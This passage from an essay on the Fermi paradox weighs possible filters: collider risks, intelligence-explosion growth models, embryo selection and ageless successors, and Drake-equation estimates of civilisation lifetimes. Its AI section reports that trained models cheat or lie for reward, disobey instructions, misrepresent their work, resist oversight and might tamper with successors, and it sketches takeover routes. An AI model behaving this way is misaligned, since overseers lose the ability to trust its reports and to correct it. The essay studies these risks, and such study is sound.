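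This doesn't make colliders dangerous, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and the probability of disaster if the argument fails may itself be tiny. Physicists can also lower the total probability of disaster with several independent arguments, since all of them would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. The survival of dense stars provides one such argument, as it does not depend on any theory of how black holes decay. But *Probing the Improbable* does rule out using a figure like 10<sup>-40</sup> to measure how safe people are.

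#### Physics as a filter

A hidden danger of this kind could be an almost perfect filter. But cosmic rays strike planets everywhere, so the argument from nature also applies to other civilisations. A physics filter would probably require conditions that nature never produces, and known physics gives no particular reason to expect such a filter.

The laws of physics are the same for every civilisation, so a physics experiment that would destroy one planet would destroy any planet where it was run. If people put the chance of this at one in a billion for a certain experiment, they think it is probably harmless everywhere, and they do not expect one civilisation in a billion to die of it. The silent sky could raise that chance, but only modestly. If someone thought the silence had a one in ten chance of occurring without such a danger, it could multiply the odds by ten at most, to about one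 in a hundred million.

Even if vacuum decay were possible, it could not have ended millions of civilisations one at a time while leaving the Earth intact, because a single vacuum bubble would cross the Galaxy in about 100,000 years and destroy every civilisation in it. A black hole or a strangelet that consumed one planet would leave other civilisations intact, and they could then make the same mistake.

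## Measurements of self-improving artificial intelligence

A plague or a nuclear war has no aims, so people out of its reach survive. A machine more capable than its makers, and with a reason to remove them, could search for the survivors. If such a machine is possible and would turn on its makers, it would pass the test of completeness more easily than most destroyers.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building a better successor.

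Good's argument is only about ability. An AI would end its makers' civilisation only if it also had goals that conflicted with theirs, escaped their control, and then killed or permanently displaced them. Researchers have many measurements of self-improvement, some evidence about control and almost none about extinction.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers observe that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the process does not require a program to rewrite its own code. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres could form a loop, as long as improvements from one cycle help produce the next. But AI can help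 with research for years without starting a self-sustaining process.

### Growth that accelerates and growth that fades

A simple model of the loop appears in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research effort, then

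d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>.

λ measures how much research speeds up at a given moment when effort increases, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Their ratio, *r* = λ/β, is the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

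For the accelerating case, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The fading case below keeps β at 1.01 but lowers λ to 0.62. Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold.

| Case | *r* | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
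|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.39 | 3.4 months | about 2 weeks | 17 months |
| Steady | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| Fading | 0.61 | 5.9 months | over 3 years | 12.5 years |

The data do not show which case is right. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three subfields extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues list errors that could make the estimates too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years covered, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

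If the accelerating case continued, the software would become infinitely good after about 19 months, so the model must break down before then. Ord shows that this infinity also depends on the equation's form. For instance, if d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*, *A* eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

### Computing power and experiment time

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and nobody added chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

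A shortage of computing power would matter little if small experiments could show what works in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small tests, but other results may not hold in larger models. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

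Better software may also be useless without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the software and *T* is the computing power used in training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better software doesn't raise capability unless computing power also increases. Past algorithmic progress has in fact helped large models much more than small ones. But researchers expected computers to keep getting larger, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large ones. They might find other methods if chips became scarce.

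The time each round of improvement takes is a separate limit. A large training run can take three months or more, yet the ninth doubling in the accelerating case takes about two weeks. If every round took three months, only five full rounds would fit into 17 months, and each would have to make the software about three and a half times better. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. He expects growth to stop being faster than exponential when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. They might shorten it a good deal by improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, but how far this can go is unclear.

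### How much AI research AI already does

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

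This forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every three months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach about four working years by mid-2028, compared with about six working weeks if it doubled every seven months. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, because they are nearly too easy for the best models. The horizon is also based on a success rate of one half, which is too low for work that nobody checks.

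Companies' own records show how much they use AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. They also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot check the result. According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

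None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Code is only part of research, and a company can spend heavily on agents that add little. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But GPT-6, one of the most capable models yet released, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

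METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further one per cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The AI models started from a highly optimised version and had budgets of up to $10,000, but made only small contributions. By that estimate, people would have gained about four per cent for $10,000. The task may be unusually hard for AI because people had already found the easy gains, but an intelligence explosion would need AI to keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone.

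### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could go on accelerating if nobody added researchers or chips. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the link from software to AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and get about 6.5. The remaining quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

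The best available estimate is that engineers' productivity rises by about 9 per cent for each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

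Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only part of research, so the true value may be well below 9 per cent. But they also believe the gain per point is growing, which an average over 16 points would not show. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to 11 per cent if the return to research were 1.4, which is close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, instead of 1. It is reasonable to conclude that the loop did not sustain itself over this period, but the calculation is too rough to show how far it was from the threshold.

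Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet crossed the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. In lectures from later in 2026, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts much faster gains within a year or two. Earlier forecasts varied widely. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53 per cent gave at least even odds that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study on the narrower question of whether growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent.

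### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for it. He doubts the claim because good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, hardware eventually meets physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

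Supporters accept that ideas become harder to find, and the growth model already includes this as β. In agriculture, medicine and chip-making, steady progress has required ever more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that automated research could overcome diminishing returns, because progress would itself supply the extra researchers. The disagreement is therefore about the value of *r*, which could be above or below 1 on the current evidence.

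The objection about slow parts is harder to answer. Suppose that training a model needs two stages, each of which takes half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one stage by a factor of a thousand but cannot improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that stall when AI runs out of parts it can improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. A better robot could reach higher, but an explosion would require each new robot to reach enough fruit to make a better one possible.

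Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much AI research gives quick results, while biologists often have to wait for living things to grow. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving software long before it could run a laboratory or a factory.

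Limits on hardware might only delay an intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and then helps to manufacture more of them. These loops would be slower, because factories take years to build. The METR researchers find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

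Much of this dispute does little to explain why we haven't detected other civilisations. Whether AI takes 17 months or 12.5 years to improve 512-fold matters greatly to people alive today, but the difference is negligible for a civilisation that needs centuries to settle other stars. Even if progress is as slow as Thorstad argues, a civilisation could still build a machine it can't control. But slow progress would give the makers more chances to notice and correct mistakes, so more civilisations might survive.

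### From ability to loss of control and extinction

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good results, but a system can earn rewards in ways they did not intend. Christiano says current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers punish the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

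If AI research were automated, people who no longer did it would lose both the skill and the opportunity to find faults in it. A system with unwanted goals might also tamper with the training of its successors, so a single failure could affect every later generation. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. AI could also speed up safety research, but developers would have to trust the work of systems they could not fully check.

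There is good evidence that training can produce behaviour developers do not want, but much weaker evidence that it produces lasting goals hostile to people. A model that cheats on a test may have no aims beyond the test. Christiano thinks the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover, but he adds that they did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. However, even a system indifferent to people could harm them if it needed their land or electricity, or expected them to switch it off.

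The claim that losing control of AI would lead to extinction rests almost entirely on argument rather than measurement. Christiano discusses how AI systems might defeat humanity through hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. Chan and colleagues list extinction as an extreme outcome, alongside one in which humanity survives but is marginalised. An AI that runs on chips and electricity supplied by people would have a strong reason to keep them alive until machines could do their work. If it killed them sooner, it would probably fail before it could spread to other stars. Extinction is therefore less likely while AI is good only at software, though a few people might still use such a system to make a pathogen.

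### Does every civilisation build one?

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, thinks AI is a more plausible filter than nuclear weapons, which require scarce expertise and materials that governments can control. But the most advanced AI also requires scarce expertise, as well as enormous data centres, and Chan and colleagues put AI companies' spending, as a share of the American economy, above that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. AI's usefulness is a better argument that the filter would be universal, because almost any civilisation could use a machine that designs medicines or better machines, while a nuclear bomb is useful only to a civilisation with enemies. Once an AI system exists, people can also copy its software far more easily than a warhead.

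Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is itself dangerous, whatever its goals. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already threaten their own survival. If Klotz is right, the danger applies to every technical civilisation, since none could arise without general intelligence. But Klotz compares whole lineages that happened to survive with one young species that has not died out. This comparison is poor evidence that intelligent species usually destroy themselves, and it does not show that they all build thinking machines.

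Some civilisations might refuse to build self-improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, even though the companies were rich and eager to build. A less quarrelsome or more firmly governed species could presumably hold back for much longer, and even a few such exceptions would greatly weaken the filter.

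A civilisation that refuses to build self-improving AI has to maintain the ban only until it has self-sufficient settlements that an AI built at home could not reach. Suppose this takes a thousand years. If the chance of someone building the AI is 1 per cent a century, about 90 per cent of civilisations will reach that point without it, but if the chance is 50 per cent a century, only about one in a thousand will. Refusing AI might also delay a civilisation's expansion to other stars, leaving more time for someone to break the ban.

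## Genetic engineering of long-lived, highly intelligent successors

A civilisation could also be displaced by its own descendants. Some people might breed or genetically edit a line of children who are far more intelligent than everyone else and do not age, and the two groups might then compete for wealth, power and land.

Stapledon (1930) gave an early version of the idea in *Last and First Men*, a novel about a long succession of human species. One of them, the Third Men, is skilled at breeding animals, and a faction decides to breed people for intelligence alone. After thousands of years of failures they grow a brain that fills a concrete turret forty feet across, which they expect to live for ever. The brain becomes their ruler and later makes some 10,000 others like itself. The Third Men sink into servitude so slowly that they hardly notice. When the Great Brains order the slaughter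 of all useless animals, most of the servants rebel and cut off the food supply, and some of the Brains starve. The rest send out an army of humans they have bred to obey by telepathy. This army kills all the other Third Men except a few whom the Brains keep in cages for experiments.

Stapledon called *Last and First Men* a myth, not a prophecy, and it isn't evidence that any of this would happen. But it illustrates how successors could still depend on people. The Great Brains need others to feed them, so they can't destroy their makers until they have replacements, much as an AI would need people until machines could run its power stations.

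### One round of selection

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. They can then take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA, calculate a polygenic score for intelligence and implant the embryo with the highest score.

The average gain in IQ over an embryo picked at random is roughly

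gain = 15 × *i* × √(*v*/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves *v* because full siblings have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The number of standard deviations by which the best embryo exceeds the average is *i*, which is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

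Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated what selection could achieve with a highly predictive score. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes their simulation of 10 million couples, in which choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which amounts to setting *v* at 50 per cent, much higher than for real scores.

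*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the common variants these scores use could explain at least 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to put the limit at 14 per cent, and reports that a score published in 2022 explained only 4.9 per cent. The formula converts these percentages to IQ points.

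| Assumed quality of the score | *v* | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| All common variants, perfectly measured | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Limit from the study of siblings | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Score published in 2022 | 4.9% | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The last row agrees fairly well with a separate simulation by Shai Carmi and colleagues, in which the best of ten embryos was about three points above the group's average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

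Few couples would gain even that much. A typical round of IVF yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allowed for such losses in two real groups of patients and, using the genetic scores available in 2016, found expected gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

### Why weak scores are weaker still among siblings

Researchers usually build a polygenic score by comparing unrelated people, who differ in upbringing as well as genes. If a variant is common among families that own many books, researchers may mistake an effect of the books for an effect of the variant. This error does no harm when predicting which of two strangers will do better at school, but it makes the score less useful for choosing between embryos from the same couple, which would grow up with the same books. Patrick Turley, an economist quoted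 in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, says that these already weak predictors "will perform even worse when used to select embryos".

A couple's embryos also tend to resemble each other. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that a couple has only about a 3 per cent chance of producing both a viable embryo with a high score for educational attainment and a viable embryo with a low score.

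More embryos and better scores both bring diminishing returns. A hundred embryos give only about 1.6 times the gain of ten. The gain is proportional to the square root of *v*, so a score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

### What clinics and laboratories can do

Two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began offering intelligence predictions for embryos in 2025. Scores have improved since 2022, if the companies' own figures are right. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports a proprietary score with an effect of about 0.36 within families, against 0.40 between them. By the formula above, 0.36 would give a gain of about 5.9 points from ten embryos. This is close to the limit that the sibling study implied, so independent researchers should test it before anyone relies on it. No one can yet check the results in adults, because the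 first child selected with a polygenic score was born in 2020.

Editing could in principle go further than selection, which can only choose among the variants that the parents already have. *Embryo editing* calculates from older data that 15 edits might add 6.35 points, and 30 about 14. But a variant that predicts intelligence may only be near the one that causes the difference, and changing it would then do nothing. Each edit can also damage the DNA elsewhere, and no one is close to making hundreds of safe edits for intelligence. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, after trying to change a single gene that affects HIV infection, and went to prison for it. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to research embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing inherited disease.

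### Repeated rounds in the laboratory

Very large gains would probably require iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn these cells into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos. They would repeat the process without waiting for any of the embryos to become a child. If one round took six months, ten would take five years, whereas ten ordinary human generations take about 250 years.

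Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten in each round would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. These are upper limits because selection gradually uses up the useful genetic variation. Even a 65-point gain would give an average child a higher IQ than almost anyone now alive. They judged that ordinary embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, while eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

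The main obstacle is making those eggs and sperm. Japanese researchers bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs in 2016, but nobody has done this with human cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half of their chromosomes. Only about 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Iterated selection would need this process to work reliably many times in a row.

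Even then, the forecasts in IQ points could be badly wrong. Researchers fit the scores to ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the small effects would still add up in a genome unlike any that has existed. Animal breeding suggests that they might, though with harmful side effects. Modern meat chickens grow to more than four times the weight of 1950s birds at the same age, but often have trouble with their legs and hearts. In people, UCLA Anderson Review notes that the variants linked to finishing college also raise the risk of bipolar disorder. One round of selection would add little to that risk, but ten rounds for the same trait could add a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom also warn of inbreeding unless the process starts with many donors.

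### Ending ageing

A civilisation could engineer high intelligence without long life, or long life without high intelligence. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. To end ageing, doctors would have to stop that rise by preventing or repairing many kinds of damage at once, including mutations, worn-out cells and clumps of misfolded protein. Curing one disease would do much less. A complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because people saved from cancer would soon die of something else.

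Experiments on laboratory animals show that ageing can be slowed. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's group found that changing a single gene more than doubled the lifespan of a roundworm. Mouse lifespans have proved harder to extend. In a 2009 study, the drug rapamycin extended the lives of middle-aged mice by roughly a tenth. No treatment has produced a comparable result in people, and nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

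A person who did not age could still die in an accident, an epidemic or a war. If the risk of death stayed at one in a thousand a year, roughly that of a young American adult, people would live 1,000 years on average. Half would be dead after 693 years, and only about one in 22,000 would reach 10,000.

That is still long enough to change who holds wealth and power. Savings that grew by 2 per cent a year after inflation would increase about 20,000-fold in 500 years. Wealthy families and foundations can already outlast their founders, but heirs divide estates and quarrel over them. An ageless owner would not have to hand anything on. Older people might also never leave the best posts, which would keep younger people out of them.

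Rulers are the more worrying case, because death sometimes ends a dictatorship that nothing else could. But rulers also lose power through coups, revolts and defeats. If a ruler had a 5 per cent chance each year of being removed in one of these ways, the average reign would be 20 years, even for someone who never aged. An ageless dictator would be most dangerous in a state that had already made coups and revolts very unlikely.

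The treatment's social effects depend heavily on whether it works on adults. If it does, people can demand it for themselves, and the conflict is over price and access. If it works only on embryos, parents grow old while their children do not, and no adult can join the ageless group. Stapledon's Great Brains limited the lifespan of the successor species they designed to about 3,000 years, so that it would never think itself the final form of life.

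### The argument over two human species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a treaty to prevent such a division. Countries that signed it would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in a heritable way. They argue that human rights depend on recognising everyone as a member of one species. A new species or subspecies might lose that protection or deny it to others, which, in the words of the draft treaty, "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". The altered might regard ordinary people as inferior, and ordinary people might attack first out of fear.

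Annas and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof. They argue that no scientist or company has the right to make a decision that affects the whole species, so the activity should be illegal until its supporters persuade the world to allow it.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that such fears are partly unfounded and that there are better responses to the real risks than broad bans. Bostrom expects a continuous range of people with different alterations, overlapping with the unaltered, rather than two separate camps. He points out that laws already protect people of very unequal abilities from one another, and argues that posthumans could have dignity too. On this view, societies should give altered people equal rights and enforce those rights, rather than prevent their birth.

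Bostrom and Toby Ord also address the burden of proof with the reversal test, which appears in Bostrom's slides, *Genetic Interventions*. The test is to ask anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes should explain why the present level happens to be best. This is a fair challenge to people who dislike all enhancement, but Annas and colleagues can meet it because they worry about a period in which two unequal groups live side by side, and the slides list transition costs and risk among the possible replies.

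Bostrom seems right about modest enhancement. A population in which some people gain six IQ points would look much like the present one, and people produced by selecting ordinary human genetic variants could still have children with everyone else. His confidence in the law is less convincing if a small group gains 100 points, because that group might soon write the laws. The treaty bans altered embryos but not choosing among unaltered ones, so ordinary selection would remain legal, and perhaps iterated selection too.

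### Slower than machines

In the accelerating case of the growth model for AI, software improves 512-fold in 17 months. A human pregnancy takes nine months, and the child then needs about twenty years to grow up. Laboratories could shorten the selection to a few years, but they could not shorten the childhood. People also cannot copy an educated adult as they copy a program.

The number of successors would also grow slowly. If a separate line began with 1,000 people and doubled every 25 years, it would take about 500 years to reach a billion. The number would grow much faster if many ordinary parents used genetic engineering, but the altered children would then grow up in millions of ordinary families, which makes a war between the two groups harder to imagine.

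Governments would have decades to see how the first children turned out and to change the law before there were many more. A mistake would be hard to undo, however, because the children would be people with rights and could not be switched off like machines. A more intelligent generation might also bring other dangers closer by speeding up research into AI or pathogens.

### Universality and completeness

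Any species with heritable differences in intelligence could breed for it, even without reading its genes. Medicine gives people a reason to develop more powerful methods. Robert Sparrow, whose abstract appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, points out that breeding human cells through several generations in the laboratory could help scientists study inherited disorders. In surveys that Bostrom's slides cite, approval of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence was only 28 per cent in 2004. But public resistance might not last. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF if they were infertile rose from 18 per cent in 1969 to 53 per cent in 1978, after the first IVF baby was born.

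For genetic engineering to act as a filter, the altered people must form a separate group, turn against the rest and win completely, and this must happen in almost every civilisation. Suppose that nine civilisations in ten develop the technology, that half of those split into rival groups, and that half of the splits end with the destruction of the original species. These figures are guesses, and probably too high. About 22 per cent of civilisations would then lose their original species, which gives a filter strength of only 0.11.

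Even that overstates the effect, because the victors would inherit the cities, laboratories and libraries, and might spread through space themselves.

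## Mathematical models of how long civilisations last

A civilisation's lifespan can be calculated in the same way as an ageless person's. Its hazard rate is the probability per year that it ends, given that it has lasted until then. Several researchers have estimated this rate, or the lifetime that follows from it, and asked whether it could explain why we have detected no other civilisations. Because they have no record of other civilisations, their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

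### The Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that we could detect at any one time:

*N* = *R* × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub> × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub> × *L*.

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*<sub>p</sub> is the share of stars with planets, and *n*<sub>e</sub> is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a share *f*<sub>l</sub> of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a share *f*<sub>i</sub> of the planets with life, and a share *f*<sub>c</sub> of the intelligent species develop technology that others could detect. *L* is the average time a civilisation remains detectable.

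The factors before *L* in the Drake equation, multiplied together, give the rate at which new civilisations appear. If one appears every century and each lasts 300 years (*L* = 300), about three exist at any time.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, uses the equation to argue that AI could explain the silence. He assumes that the three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 and the three biological ones to 0.1, and calls that second value optimistic. One new civilisation then appears each century, and *N* is about 0.01*L*. If *L* is 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy contains one or two detectable civilisations at a time, and radio searches would probably miss them.

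Garrett bases his value of *L*, 100 to 200 years, on which of two technologies arrives first. He thinks superintelligent AI might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sufficient settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries, because spaceflight is subject to limits on energy and materials that don't apply to software. If AI destroys nearly all civilisations before they settle a second planet, they can last only about as long as settlement would have taken. His estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI comes first, and it uses no measurement of any civilisation's lifetime. Garrett also has to assume that the AI perishes with its makers, because otherwise his filter would not explain why we have detected nothing.

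The silence is weak evidence for this estimate because it is also consistent with many other values of *L*. Garrett notes that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, so a Galaxy with a hundred such civilisations might seem just as quiet. He also notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the biological factors. If their product were one in a million, a civilisation would appear only once every ten million years, and each could last ten million years without *N* rising above about one.

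Another difficulty with *L* is that an average can hide the few civilisations that matter most. Suppose that 999,999 civilisations in a million last 150 years and the remaining one lasts a billion years. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, the Galaxy would contain between one and two short-lived civilisations and about ten billion-year ones.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, doubt that a "typical" *L* exists. They study technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as radio signals, and assume that the number of traces with lifetime *L* falls off as *L*<sup>−α</sup> between one year and a billion years. If α is 1.5, the average lifetime is about 31,600 years, but half of the traces last less than about four years. *L* can also differ from the lifetime of the civilisation. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity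 is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, point out that a trace may last much longer than its makers, and that a civilisation could stop using radio and carry on.

### An upper limit from the lack of contact

The Drake equation can also be solved for *L*. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, start from the fact that nobody has contacted us and ask how long civilisations could last. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each produces a technological civilisation exactly once, and that each supports life for about five billion years. The average number of civilisations alive at any time is then

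*N* = 1,000,000 × *L* / 5,000,000,000.

For *N* to be no more than one, *L* can be at most 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound and not a prediction.

The number of habitable planets is very uncertain. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million plausible, which gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. They cite a recent estimate with a central value of 250,000 planets, which would give a limit of 20,000 years. Their assumption about life matters even more. They argue that life starts readily and that evolution tends towards complexity, so intelligence will eventually evolve. Their main evidence is Earth's history, but any observers here were bound to find that evolution had produced intelligence. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises to five million years.

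Even with their optimistic assumptions, the lack of contact does not show that *N* is at most one. If civilisations appear at random and the Galaxy contains three others on average, there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains none at a given moment. A perfect search that found nobody would therefore limit *L* to about 15,000 years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Our searches are far from perfect, and Rahvar and Rouhani accept that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist at the same time without ever detecting each other. By their reasoning, the silence becomes hard to explain only if civilisations last much longer than 100,000 years. It is therefore compatible with a species surviving its dangerous inventions for ten times as long as humans have had writing.

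### When many people can end a civilisation

These estimates do not identify what ends a civilisation. Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) attributes the end to biotechnology. It argues that every species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) describes a model by Cooper in which a population of ten billion grows by 2 per cent a year, and each person has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. It takes 8,000 years on average for the population to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counts as extinction.

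That is a surprisingly long time, because ten billion people would launch about a thousand attacks in the first year. The explanation must be that each attack also removes potential attackers. A population growing by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, so it can recover from one such attack in that time, and about 290,000 people would produce attacks at that rate. On Sotos's figures, the model would therefore describe a sudden collapse followed by thousands of years with a population of a few hundred thousand.

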